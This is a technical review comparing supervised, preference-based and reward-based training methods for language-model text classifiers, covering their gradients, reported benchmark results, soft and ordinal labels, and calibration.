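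Liao and colleagues designed RLLR (reinforcement learning with label-sensitive reward), which adds preference pairs whose labels differ. For example, an explanation ending in "positive" is preferred to one ending in "neutral". RLLR improved on SFT by an average of 1.54 per cent and on ordinary RLHF by 0.69 per cent. Taken at face value, these averages mean that ordinary RLHF was about 0.85 per cent ahead of SFT, so more than half of RLLR's gain over SFT did not depend on the new pairs.

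RLLR's results are evidence for reinforcement learning with a reward model, not for DPO. The labels alone determine which answer is preferred in a label-sensitive pair, so a program that checks the label could pick the same answer without any preference data.

### Is it the length or the information?

With bare labels, DPO scored between 1.2 points below SFT and 0.2 points above it. With written reasons and pairs in the matching format, it scored slightly above SFT. This could be because DPO needs long answers, or because it needs pairs with information that the labels lack. The forms in the polarization study had such information, since they came from larger models and included those models' interpretations of each post.

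The school maths problems in Xie and colleagues' experiment help to separate the two explanations. The answers are long, but DPO's rejected answer was always an empty string, so the model couldn't learn from it how a solution goes wrong. DPO scored 93.8 per cent and SFT 94.6, so long answers were not enough for DPO to beat SFT. Conversely, P2C's classifier doesn't write anything, but comparisons from people and vote records still improved it by about a point. However, P2C used a different loss and compared texts instead of labels.

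Both cases favour information over length as the explanation, but neither is a clean test. The polarization study also lacks an important control, SFT on the preferred forms alone. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this would recover much of DPO's small gain, because most of the improvement in their experiments came from the preferred answers. A better experiment would train one model to write bare labels and another to write reasons, and give each some pairs computed from labels and some in which people had also ranked the wrong answers.

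## What does rewarding correct labels achieve without any preferences?

If a program can check the model's labels, training doesn't require pairs of answers. The model answers, and the program gives a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1. It uses the same labels as SFT and no preferences. If it beats SFT, a gain that researchers credit to preferences may come from rewarding the model for correct answers instead.

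### The gradient for a single label

Suppose a model answers with one label and gives the correct one a probability of p. Its average reward is then p. Training on the reward raises p itself, while SFT raises log p, and calculus connects the two:

gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

The reward gradient is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p. Cross-entropy pushes the correct label's score up by 1 − p, and the reward pushes it up by p(1 − p). For the dragging plot, where p is 0.64, these are 0.36 and 0.23. When p is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so the reward has almost no effect when the model gives the correct label a very low probability.

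This protects the model from some wrong labels. If an annotator labels the dragging-plot sentence "very negative", which the model gives a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy pushes that label up by 0.99 and "positive" down by 0.64. The reward gradient makes the same two changes at a hundredth of the strength. But it also shrinks the update when the model gives a correct label a low probability, so the model learns hard sentences very slowly. None of the experiments below used deliberately wrong labels, so the only evidence for this protection is the derivation.

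The two methods also end up in different places when labels conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of readers call a sentence "positive", 40 per cent call it "neutral", and the model considers only these two labels. The average push on "positive" is:

cross-entropy: 0.6 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × p = 0.6 − p

reward: 0.6 × p(1 − p) − 0.4 × p(1 − p) = 0.2 × p(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "positive". The first push reaches zero when p is 0.6, the share of readers who chose "positive", while the second stays above zero until p reaches 1. Both models predict "positive", but the one trained on the reward loses the information that readers disagreed.

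*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much the factor p can slow learning. It trained an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. With a reward of 1 or 0, the classifier made no meaningful progress, even when it sampled many answers for each picture, whereas training with cross-entropy improved it steadily. The problem should be milder for a pretrained language model choosing among five film grades, because its first guesses are much more likely to be right.

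### How GRPO changes the weights

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the push on the correct label becomes:

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

The table compares the three pushes:

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Reward of 1 or 0 | GRPO |
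|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

GRPO gives hard examples about ten times as much weight as the plain reward does, but only a tenth as much as cross-entropy does. When the correct label's probability is above 0.5, GRPO gives more weight than cross-entropy, mostly to texts that the model already labels correctly.

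Groups are small in practice, which makes hard texts even harder to learn from. If the model draws 16 answers and the correct label has a probability of 0.01, all 16 are wrong 85 per cent of the time. Every answer then has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that text.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, in the ideal case, GRPO maximises the arcsine of the square root of p, the probability of a correct answer. SFT maximises the logarithm of p. They see no reason to prefer either to plain p, and compare the choice to the old one between log loss and hinge loss in classification. If a model can fit every training example, all three objectives are highest when p is 1. This assumes that each text has one fixed label, which the 60/40 sentence above does not have.

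### Many reasons for one label

So far there has been little reason to use the reward, because with five labels a program can calculate cross-entropy exactly, and its gradient is stronger where the model is wrong. There is more reason to use the reward when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label.

A model might label a review "positive" despite its complaint about a dragging plot, either because the praise comes last or because a slow plot is a small fault next to two good performances. When the model reasons before it answers, the probability of "positive" is the total probability of all the reasoning that ends in that label, and there are far too many possible pieces of reasoning to add up. SFT needs a specific one to copy, and the label doesn't include it. A developer can pay people to write the reasoning or take it from a larger model. Reinforcement learning needs neither,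 because it lets the model write its own reasoning and rewards any that leads to the correct label.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves that the cross-entropy gradient in this setting is the average gradient over the successful attempts. Its method, MaxRL, divides the summed gradient of the successful attempts by their number instead of by the number of all attempts. With 16 attempts and a p of 0.01, this raises the factor on the cross-entropy gradient from 0.01 to about 0.15, and more attempts bring it closer to 1. On ImageNet, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy when given enough attempts.

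A correct label doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that GRPO favours sound reasoning anyway, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Its formula for the average advantage of sound reasoning is:

(1 − c) × (a − b) / standard deviation of the rewards

Unsound reasoning rarely gives the right answer to a maths problem, but when there are only two labels to choose from, it is right about half the time. Suppose half of all attempts use sound reasoning, which is right 95% of the time. The advantage of sound reasoning is then 0.93 if unsound reasoning is right 2% of the time, but only 0.50 if it is right 50% of the time. Rewarding correct labels is therefore a less effective way to teach reasoning than rewarding correct maths answers, and it becomes less effective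 as the number of labels falls.

### Guess, think, answer

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to combine the benefits of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model writes a guess, then some reasoning, then a final answer. Cross-entropy trains the guess, and GRPO trains the rest. GRPO samples 16 attempts per text and gives each one point for the correct label and one for following the format. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, training drops the cross-entropy gradient for that step.

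They tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three:

| Dataset | Classes | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 5 | 32.0 | 60.8 | 58.1 | 61.6 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 18 | 47.8 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 92.7 |
| Emotion | 6 | 50.5 | 92.2 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| BBC News | 5 | 65.4 | 97.6 | 93.9 | 98.0 |

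GRPO alone scored below SFT in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 18.6 points. It also scored below SFT on label tasks in Xie and colleagues' study. The gap was largest for Llama, which also had the lowest average accuracy before training. This is expected from the factor p, although Qwen2.5 started at 12 per cent on SST-5 and GRPO still came within about 2 points of SFT. Even after 10,000 steps on SST-5, or about ten passes through the data, GRPO remained behind GTA.

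GTA beat SFT in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The smallest gain, on BBC News, amounts to one article out of 1,000. Zeng and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs.

Most of GTA's lead over GRPO comes from the supervised guess. When all three parts were trained with rewards, Qwen2.5 scored 57.4 per cent on SST-5, below ordinary GRPO's 58.6. When the guess was trained with cross-entropy instead, it scored 61.6. SFT alone scored 60.7, so everything else in GTA, including the reasoning, added only 0.9 points. The paper shows two cases where the reasoning corrected a wrong guess, but doesn't count how often this happened or how often the reasoning changed a correct guess to a wrong answer. It also doesn't report the guess's test accuracy, which would show whether the reasoning improves on the guess overall.

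### PPO on standard language tasks

The most favourable result for correctness rewards comes from Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes SST-2, CoLA and MRPC. The reward was 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted answer. For the one task that asks for a similarity score from 0 to 5, the reward depended on the distance from the correct score. PPO averaged 84.8 on the test sets, compared with 78.5 for SFT.

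More than a third of that lead comes from SFT's strangely low score of 73.8 per cent on the SST-2 test set. The model scored 75.7 per cent with no training, and SFT scored 96.4 per cent on the validation set. A drop of almost 23 points between two samples of the same film reviews suggests that something went wrong with the test answers. On the validation sets, PPO led by an average of only 2.2 points over the same nine scores, and it trailed SFT slightly on SST-2.

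Even the 2.2 points may overstate PPO's advantage. Somayajula and colleagues drew each test answer at random according to the model's probabilities, whereas most studies take the most likely label. With random draws, the expected score is the average p, which is what the reward maximises. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every text would score about 80 per cent instead of 100. They also tuned PPO's batch size for each task but used one fixed size for SFT.

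Reasoning can't explain much of the gain, because the prompt ends with the tag that opens the answer, and the instructions allow only a label inside it. On SuperGLUE, a harder collection of tasks, PPO averaged 78.3, against 54.9 for the untrained model with examples in its prompt. Somayajula and colleagues didn't report SFT results there, so these scores don't help compare PPO with SFT.

### Documents and classes the model hasn't seen

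Correctness rewards look better when the test differs from the training. Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to sort scanned documents into classes such as letter, invoice and budget. They used SFT on the class name, or GRPO with eight attempts per document and rewards for the format and the correct class. The main models learned from 1,600 old scans in 16 classes. A second pair saw only ten of the classes. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

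| Test | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Old scans, all 16 classes | 85.62 | 77.50 |
| Modern documents, all 16 classes | 94.23 | 96.21 |
| Ten classes seen in training | 89.29 | 90.18 |
| Six classes not seen in training | 43.23 | 78.65 |
| Trained on images, tested on extracted text | 60.62 | 52.50 |
| Trained on extracted text, tested on images | 43.75 | 25.00 |

The gap between the SFT and GRPO models is by far the largest on unseen classes. The SFT model had mostly learned to repeat the ten class names it was trained on. When Jungo and Fischer showed it documents from those ten classes but listed only the other six in the prompt, it still gave the old name 77 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the GRPO model. Running GRPO after SFT only partly fixed this, reaching 48 per cent accuracy on the unseen classes.

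Llama 2 failed in a similar way after SFT on SST-2. When asked to rate Amazon reviews from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 1 per cent right, compared with 27 per cent before training and 39 per cent after PPO. Both cases look like the Sokoban model that failed to adapt to new names for its moves. Varying the names during SFT largely fixed the Sokoban model's problem, but neither of the other two studies tested this.

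The other rows are less favourable to GRPO. SFT transferred better between images and text in both directions. The scores on the old scans with 16 classes are all multiples of 1/160, so that test set apparently held 160 documents, and the 8-point gap is a difference of 13 documents. GRPO training was also unstable. The model trained on 16 classes began to put its answer before its reasoning, which may be why the GRPO model trained on only ten classes did slightly better on the full test, at 78.75 per cent.

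### Does reasoning help classification at all?

Jungo and Fischer also made their GRPO model skip its reasoning, and its accuracy on the ten familiar classes fell from 90 to 76 per cent. But in roughly a third of cases the model put its whole argument inside the answer tag, where the program couldn't find the label, and this formatting problem may explain much of the fall. Skipping the reasoning raised accuracy from 88 to 91 per cent for the model trained with SFT first.

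The broadest test, *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), compares direct answers with several styles of reasoning in nine models, without any fine-tuning. The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the five large models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max.

| Task | Direct answer | Step by step | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
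| Types of question | 87.7 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 77.5 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 62.8 | 64.1 | 67.9 |

Reasoning makes little difference when classifying topics, questions and film reviews. Long reasoning helps on average with irony and sarcasm, where the literal meaning differs from the intended one, but the effect varies widely between models. Kimi K2 gained 12.5 points on sarcasm, while Gemini and Qwen3-Max lost a little.

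More elaborate methods often lowered scores. Exploring a tree of alternative arguments cut GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0. Many of the methods also used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

Among small models, step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on sarcasm from 32.0 to 53.0 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 62.1 to 52.2. Qwen's direct answers to a yes-or-no question had been right only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, so it must have heavily favoured one answer. Reasoning reduced that bias, but a few hundred labelled examples might have done the same.

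The main difficulty with applying such results to trained classifiers is that SFT can improve a model much more than thinking does. Zeng and colleagues found that thinking raised the untrained Qwen3-4B from 45.9 to 50.6 per cent on SST-5 and from 51.2 to 58.0 per cent on Emotion, while SFT without thinking raised it to 61.7 and 92.2 per cent.

In *Trustworthiness-as-Reward*, Zhao, Shen and Pan (2025) compared reasoning with direct answers after training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to assign topics to medical abstracts, with the F1 score of its answer as the reward. In the versions with reasoning, the model answered 15 yes-or-no questions about the abstract before assigning topics.

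| Training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.820 | 0.786 or 0.802 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.819 | 0.821 |

The paper gives two figures for SFT with reasoning. By both, reasoning lowered the score after SFT alone, and adding GRPO only made up the loss. GRPO without SFT reached only 0.638. The best score, 0.835, came from also rewarding correct answers to the 15 questions. The paper's conclusion reports a gain of about 0.15 over plain SFT, but its tables show 0.015.

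### What this means for gains credited to preferences

Somayajula and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between a correctness reward and one learned from preferences. They had Llama 2 write four answers for each of 5,000 film reviews from SST-2, each answer containing a label and a short analysis. GPT-4o ranked the answers, first by whether the label was correct and then by the quality of the analysis. They then trained a BERT model on these rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss and used it as the reward model for PPO.

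Accuracy fell from 96.4 per cent with the simple reward to 89.7 per cent with the learned one, but GPT-4o's average rating of the analyses rose from 3.5 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Somayajula and colleagues suspect that the reward model had too little data and that PPO exploited its mistakes. A better reward model might match the simple reward's accuracy, but it could hardly beat a program that checks the label without error.

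The size of a gain is also weak evidence of its cause. On SST-5, GTA improved on SFT by an average of 0.8 points and ClaHF by 1.5. On Emotion, the other dataset they share, the gains were 0.7 and 0.6. The models differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but GTA made its gains without ranking any wrong labels.

ClaHF's gain is still more likely to come from a second model or the extra training than from rewarding correct labels. ClaHF's classifiers write no reasoning, so the closest match among these experiments is the medical model that answered directly. GRPO after SFT changed that model's F1 by 0.0002, possibly because the gradient was small. After ten epochs of SFT, p is probably close to 1 for most training texts, and at p = 0.99 the plain reward's gradient is less than 0.01.

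For models that write reasons, there is a stronger case that the gain comes from checking answers against the label rather than from pairing them. In the polarization study, for example, a program could have given the paired forms rewards of 1 and 0 instead of treating them as a preference. Unless a study includes that control, the pairing may have added nothing to its gain.

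## Can a different supervised loss do the same work?

An ordinary supervised loss can use much of the relative information in preferences if the dataset records it or someone can express it as a rule. Annotators' votes and the order of film grades are the easiest cases.

### Votes as soft labels

A classifier might give a probability of 0.75 for "positive" both to the text that nine out of ten annotators called positive and to the text that six out of ten did. If both texts have the majority label, cross-entropy pushes the score for "positive" up by 0.25 on each. If the vote shares are soft labels, it pushes the score up by 0.15 on the first text and down by 0.15 on the second. Training on soft labels therefore moves the two scores apart in the right order, even though the loss doesn't compare the texts.

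The vote shares also contain more information than a preference between the two texts. The shares of 0.9 and 0.6 can't be recovered from the preference, because the first text would still be preferred if the votes were ten and one. P2C's lead of 0.4 to 1.7 points over soft labels, when both use the same votes, must therefore come from its training method rather than from extra information.

Small panels make vote shares unreliable. If 90 per cent of all readers would call one text positive and 60 per cent would call another positive, panels of five annotators, one for each text, would put the texts in the right order about 79 per cent of the time and tie about 16 per cent of the time.

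*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of soft labels. It compares 14 training methods on six datasets that keep each annotator's answer, on topics including hate speech, misogyny and legal problems. Soft labels clearly beat the majority label in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. They did so in 50 of the 52 combinations that measure how well the model predicts the annotators' votes, but in only 18 of the 26 that use accuracy or F1.

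Repeated labelling, which treats every annotator's answer as a separate training example, also won 68 of the 78. On average, it has the same gradient as soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows this for a version that draws one vote per text in each epoch. Repeated labelling still did better than soft labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the datasets. Kurniawan and colleagues ruled out longer training as the reason, and suspect that large models benefit from training on one answer at a time.

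Other studies also find small or no gains in accuracy. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained a small classifier on top of a frozen text encoder. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tuned a whole encoder. Both used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) used BERT on emotions, and its hard labels include every emotion that any annotator chose. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for emotions, where it shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100:

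| Study | Task | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | ChaosNLI | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| Singh and colleagues | Politeness | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Kohli | ChaosNLI | 76.9 | 77.8 |
| *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* | Emotions | 61.6 | 60.7 |

Only the first difference is clearly more than chance, and it comes from the weaker of the two ChaosNLI classifiers.

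Soft labels are much better than hard labels at teaching a model which texts people disagree about. Kohli found that the correlation between the model's uncertainty about a text and the annotators' disagreement was 0.49 with hard labels and 0.64 with soft ones. Label smoothing never raised it above 0.49. Most datasets have three to five annotators per text, but it took about ten to get most of the improvement in predicting the vote shares, and 20 to 50 to rank texts by how disputed they are.

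### The 2025 competition on disagreement

Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on a competition in which 15 teams tried to predict annotators' judgments. One of its two tasks was to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe the winning system, which had an average rank of 1.5 on this task, compared with 2.75 for the runner-up.

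The table shows errors, so lower is better. For irony and inference, the error is the sum of the differences between predicted and actual shares. For the two rating scales, it is the average number of steps the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. For every text, the baseline predicts the most frequent set of shares in the training data.

| Task | Baseline | Opt-ICL | Best other team |
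|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, yes or no | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.428 |
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 |
| Paraphrases, from −5 to 5 | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 |

The organisers counted the first three rows as ties, and the last two tasks had only 50 test items each. Disagreement also remains hard to predict. With two possible answers, an error of 0.422 means the predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

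Opt-ICL used Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model, to predict how each annotator would answer, and then combined the predictions. The prompt contained as many of that annotator's earlier answers as would fit, and training used ordinary cross-entropy on the annotators' answers rather than on soft labels. The error on sarcasm rose from 0.746 to 0.851 when Sorensen and Choi left out all but one of the earlier answers, and to 0.963 when they skipped training on the competition's own data. That training made no significant difference on the two small datasets.

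All three leading teams first predicted individual annotators' votes, which suggests that it matters who gave each vote, as well as how many votes each label received. But the teams used different models, and in a more controlled comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues, giving each annotator a separate classification head on a shared encoder ranked behind both soft labels and repeated labelling overall. The competition also didn't test new annotators, since everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data. None of the nine systems that Leonardelli and colleagues describe trained on preferences, so the results show only how well supervised learning can perform.

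### Losses that use the order of the grades

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the wrong labels, but earth mover's distance takes it into account. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, use this form for ordered classes:

distance = sum over grades of |cumulative probability in the prediction − cumulative probability in the label|

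The cumulative probability of a grade is the probability of that grade or any lower one. Here is the calculation for the dragging plot, first with the probabilities used throughout and then with those of "neutral" and "very negative" swapped:

| Grade | Label, cumulative | Prediction, cumulative | After the swap, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| negative | 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
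| neutral | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| positive | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| very positive | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earth mover's distance | | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Cross-entropy | | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The swap more than doubles the distance but leaves cross-entropy unchanged. This loss therefore provides most of what ClaHF's ranking of wrong labels was meant to add, without needing a reward model. It also leaves "neutral" and "very positive" tied, whereas ClaHF has to rank one above the other.

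For a hard label, the distance is the average number of steps between the predicted grade and the correct one. Minimising it is the same as training the model with a reward of minus the number of steps. The model therefore loses the information that readers disagreed, as it does with a reward for correct labels.

Squaring each difference before adding them fixes this. If a share G of readers choose a given grade or a lower one, and the model's cumulative probability for that grade is F, the average squared difference is:

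G × (1 − F)² + (1 − G) × F²

This loss is lowest when F equals G, so the model learns the true share of readers who chose each label. If readers are split between "positive" and "negative", the model learns to give "neutral" no probability, unlike a model trained with ClaHF's ranking loss. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) uses the squared version to predict ratings from 1 to 5.

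Another approach turns the grades into yes-or-no questions. Five grades need four questions, from "is it above very negative?" to "is it above positive?". The answers for a positive review are yes, yes, yes and no. A prediction of "neutral" gets one of them wrong and a prediction of "very negative" gets three wrong. If a separate classifier answers each question, the answers can contradict one another, for example by placing a review above "positive" but not above "neutral".

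The ordered logit model avoids such contradictions by giving each text a single score and cutting the line of scores at fixed thresholds:

P(grade k) = σ(upper threshold of k − score) − σ(lower threshold of k − score)

With thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, a review with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.46 for "positive", 0.27 for "very positive" and 0.22 for "neutral". The score also ranks reviews that have the same label, even though the labels don't distinguish between them. The model handles divisive texts poorly because the thresholds are the same for every text, so it can't move all the probability of "neutral" to the grades on either side for a single review.

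In *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025) tested the ordered logit model with BERT on two sets of exam questions. One has three levels of difficulty and about 100,000 training questions, and the other has seven school grades and 2,293 training questions. They measured ordinal error as the sum of squared differences between cumulative probabilities, with equal weight for each grade.

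| Method | Accuracy, 3 levels | Accuracy, 7 grades | Ordinal error, 7 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common level every time | 62.0% | 40.9% | 2.286 |
| Cross-entropy | 84.7% | 42.1% | 0.720 |
| Ordered logit | 86.1% | 39.3% | 0.674 |

With seven grades, the ordered logit model put more probability near the right grade but chose that grade less often. It was less accurate than always giving the most common answer. Other methods that use the order of the grades did no better than cross-entropy on the ordinal error. One of them, CORAL, predicted only the lowest and highest grades and was about as accurate as random guessing.

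Ignatev and colleagues trained RoBERTa with earth mover's distance on the competition's sarcasm ratings and reached an error of 0.800, close to the 0.792 they got by prompting the much larger GPT-4o. They report no cross-entropy model on the same task, so the result may not be due to the loss. On paraphrases, the distance loss reached 1.59, and a different design trained on soft labels with cross-entropy reached 1.66. The 1.59 figure varied by about 0.12 between runs, which is more than the gap between the two.

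An ordinal loss suits a developer who cares more about large mistakes than small ones. If only accuracy matters, these results give little reason to expect an ordinal loss to help.

### Contrast between texts

Supervised contrastive learning compares texts with each other, as P2C does, but needs only their labels. It trains the encoder to give texts of the same class similar lists of numbers. For a chosen text and another text with the same label, the loss is:

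−log [exp(similarity to the same-label text / t) / sum of exp(similarity / t) over all the other texts in the batch]

This is cross-entropy with texts as the candidates, averaged over all the same-label texts in the batch. The constant t controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose the review about the dragging plot has a similarity of 0.8 to the review of the warm, funny film and 0.5 to a negative review. With t at 0.3 and no other texts in the batch, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Training reduces the loss by moving the two positive reviews closer together and the negative one further away. Developers usually add this loss to ordinary cross-entropy.

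The method came from image recognition in 2020, and its early gains on text were largest with very few labels. One reason may be that 20 labelled reviews make 190 pairs, and each pair constrains the encoder. But the pairs contain no information beyond the 20 labels, so the method's advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows.

Supervised contrastive learning can't replace the comparisons that P2C uses. P2C learns that the review of the warm, funny film is more positive than the one that mentions a dragging plot, while supervised contrastive learning pulls their representations together as equally good examples of "positive". It also treats "neutral" and "very negative" as equally different from "positive". Related methods have had mixed results since. Bain and colleagues trained on pairs of pictures, which helped when there were few labels, but CS-KD did worse than P2C on text.

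### Contrast between whole answers

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models*, apply the same kind of contrast to models that write their answers. They argue that SFT raises the probability of good answers without ensuring that bad ones become unlikely. In their example, a model learns that 9.9 is bigger than 9.11 but might still give a high probability to an answer that ends in 9.11.

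Their method, discriminative fine-tuning (DFT), gives each answer a score, which in the basic version is the logarithm of the model's probability for it. The loss is then cross-entropy over all possible answers, multiplied by a constant τ:

loss = −τ × log [exp(score of the correct answer / τ) / sum of exp(score / τ) over all possible answers]

When τ is 1, this loss is exactly SFT, because the exponential turns each score back into the answer's probability, and those probabilities already add up to one. SFT therefore lowers the probability of wrong answers, but only as a group. A smaller τ concentrates this effect on the most likely wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, one wrong answer has 0.3 and 300 others have 0.001 each. Setting τ to 0.5 squares every probability, so the wrong answer with 0.3 makes up 99.7 per cent of the wrong answers' total instead of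 half.

Adding up all possible answers is infeasible, so DFT uses a sample that the original model generates before training starts. For chat data, Guo and colleagues add an instruction such as "You are an unhelpful assistant" to get worse answers. Each training step uses two sampled answers per example, or four for maths problems, and weights them by how likely the original model was to generate them. A running average for each prompt makes the estimate of the sum more stable. DFT2, a version that needs less computation, drops the weights and divides each score by the answer's length.

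DFT makes the sampled answers less likely without checking that they are wrong. In maths training, some of them may well be correct, since the original model, Mistral 7B, solved 52 per cent of one set of school maths problems when given worked examples.

On that set of problems, DFT scored 79.2 per cent and an existing SFT model scored 77.7. On harder maths problems, the two were almost level at 28.3 and 28.2. For the chat experiments, Guo and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 preference pairs. SFT and DFT learned only from the preferred answers, and DPO and KTO also used the rejected ones. The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks:

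| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| SFT | 61.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 63.0 |
| DPO's loss with the original model's answers as rejected ones | 57.8 |
| DFT | 62.8 |
| DFT2 | 62.6 |

DFT achieved nearly all of DPO's improvement in one stage, without the rejected answers. The method in the fourth row used the same sampled answers as DFT but did much worse, mainly on a test of following precise instructions, so the form of the loss matters. DFT scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers. It also still relied partly on preferences, since comparisons had determined which answers it learned from.

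The benchmarks cover maths, general knowledge and following instructions, and none of the experiments involved training a text classifier. Guo and colleagues wouldn't expect a classifier to need DFT. They point out that nobody trains an image classifier on the preference that "dog" is a better label than "cat" for a picture of a dog, because the classifier's loss already compares the classes. The formula supports this, because if each label is a single token and the answer must be one of the labels, DFT is ordinary cross-entropy with all the label scores divided by τ.

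### What is left for preferences

When two reviews have identical votes, soft labels and an ordinal loss can't show which is warmer, but asking people to compare the two reviews can. Developers could instead collect finer scores and train on those, but people don't always use a numerical scale consistently, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad found with phrases such as "nothing wrong".

Preferences may also help when people can recognise a better prediction but can't write down what makes it better. Kurniawan and colleagues faced this problem when classifying requests for legal help, each of which can belong to several of 33 areas of law. It is hard to write a formula for how much worse it is to miss a housing problem than to wrongly add a dispute between neighbours. They therefore showed 18 practising lawyers two classifiers' predictions for the same request and asked which was more accurate, collecting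 about 1,200 judgments.

They used the lawyers' judgments to choose a measure of quality, not to train a classifier. The judgments agreed best with two measures of how closely the predicted shares match the annotators' votes. Ordinary F1 was almost unrelated to the lawyers' choices when the classifiers were Llama models. Both of the better measures can serve as training losses, but across the six datasets, soft labels and repeated labelling matched or beat each loss on the measure it optimises in 23 of 26 cases. A reward model trained on the lawyers' choices might capture something that these measures miss, but 1,200 judgments spread over 445 requests would be very little training data.

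## Does preference training make a classifier's confidence more reliable?

A classifier with reliable confidence can act on the texts it is sure about and pass the rest to a person. The evidence on whether preferences help with this conflicts. Xu and colleagues report a lower ECE for ClaHF than for SFT on all eight datasets, with average falls of 0.94 to 3.33 percentage points. Kim and colleagues report an ECE of 6.09 for P2C with 5,000 human comparisons and 9.19 for SFT with 5,000 extra labels. But when Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same seven tasks in three ways, SFT did far better than DPO or GRPO:

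| Training | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 3.4 | 0.879 |
| DPO | 11.7 | 0.785 |
| GRPO | 13.5 | 0.809 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model can be overconfident on every text and still have a high AUROC if it is more confident when it is right.

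### What each objective does to confidence

Xie and colleagues attribute their result to what each method optimises. SFT maximises the likelihood of the labels, so it fits the model's probabilities to how often each label occurs. Training on rewards or preferences instead favours whichever answer does better, even if only slightly, and repeated updates push that answer's probability towards one.

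Their settings make this effect very strong. For the sentence that 60 per cent of readers call positive and 40 per cent call neutral, DPO with their β of 0.05 would raise a correct probability of 0.6 for "positive" to 0.9998. Their GRPO runs used a penalty of only 0.001 for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty this weak, the training objective is highest when the probability of "positive" is almost exactly one.

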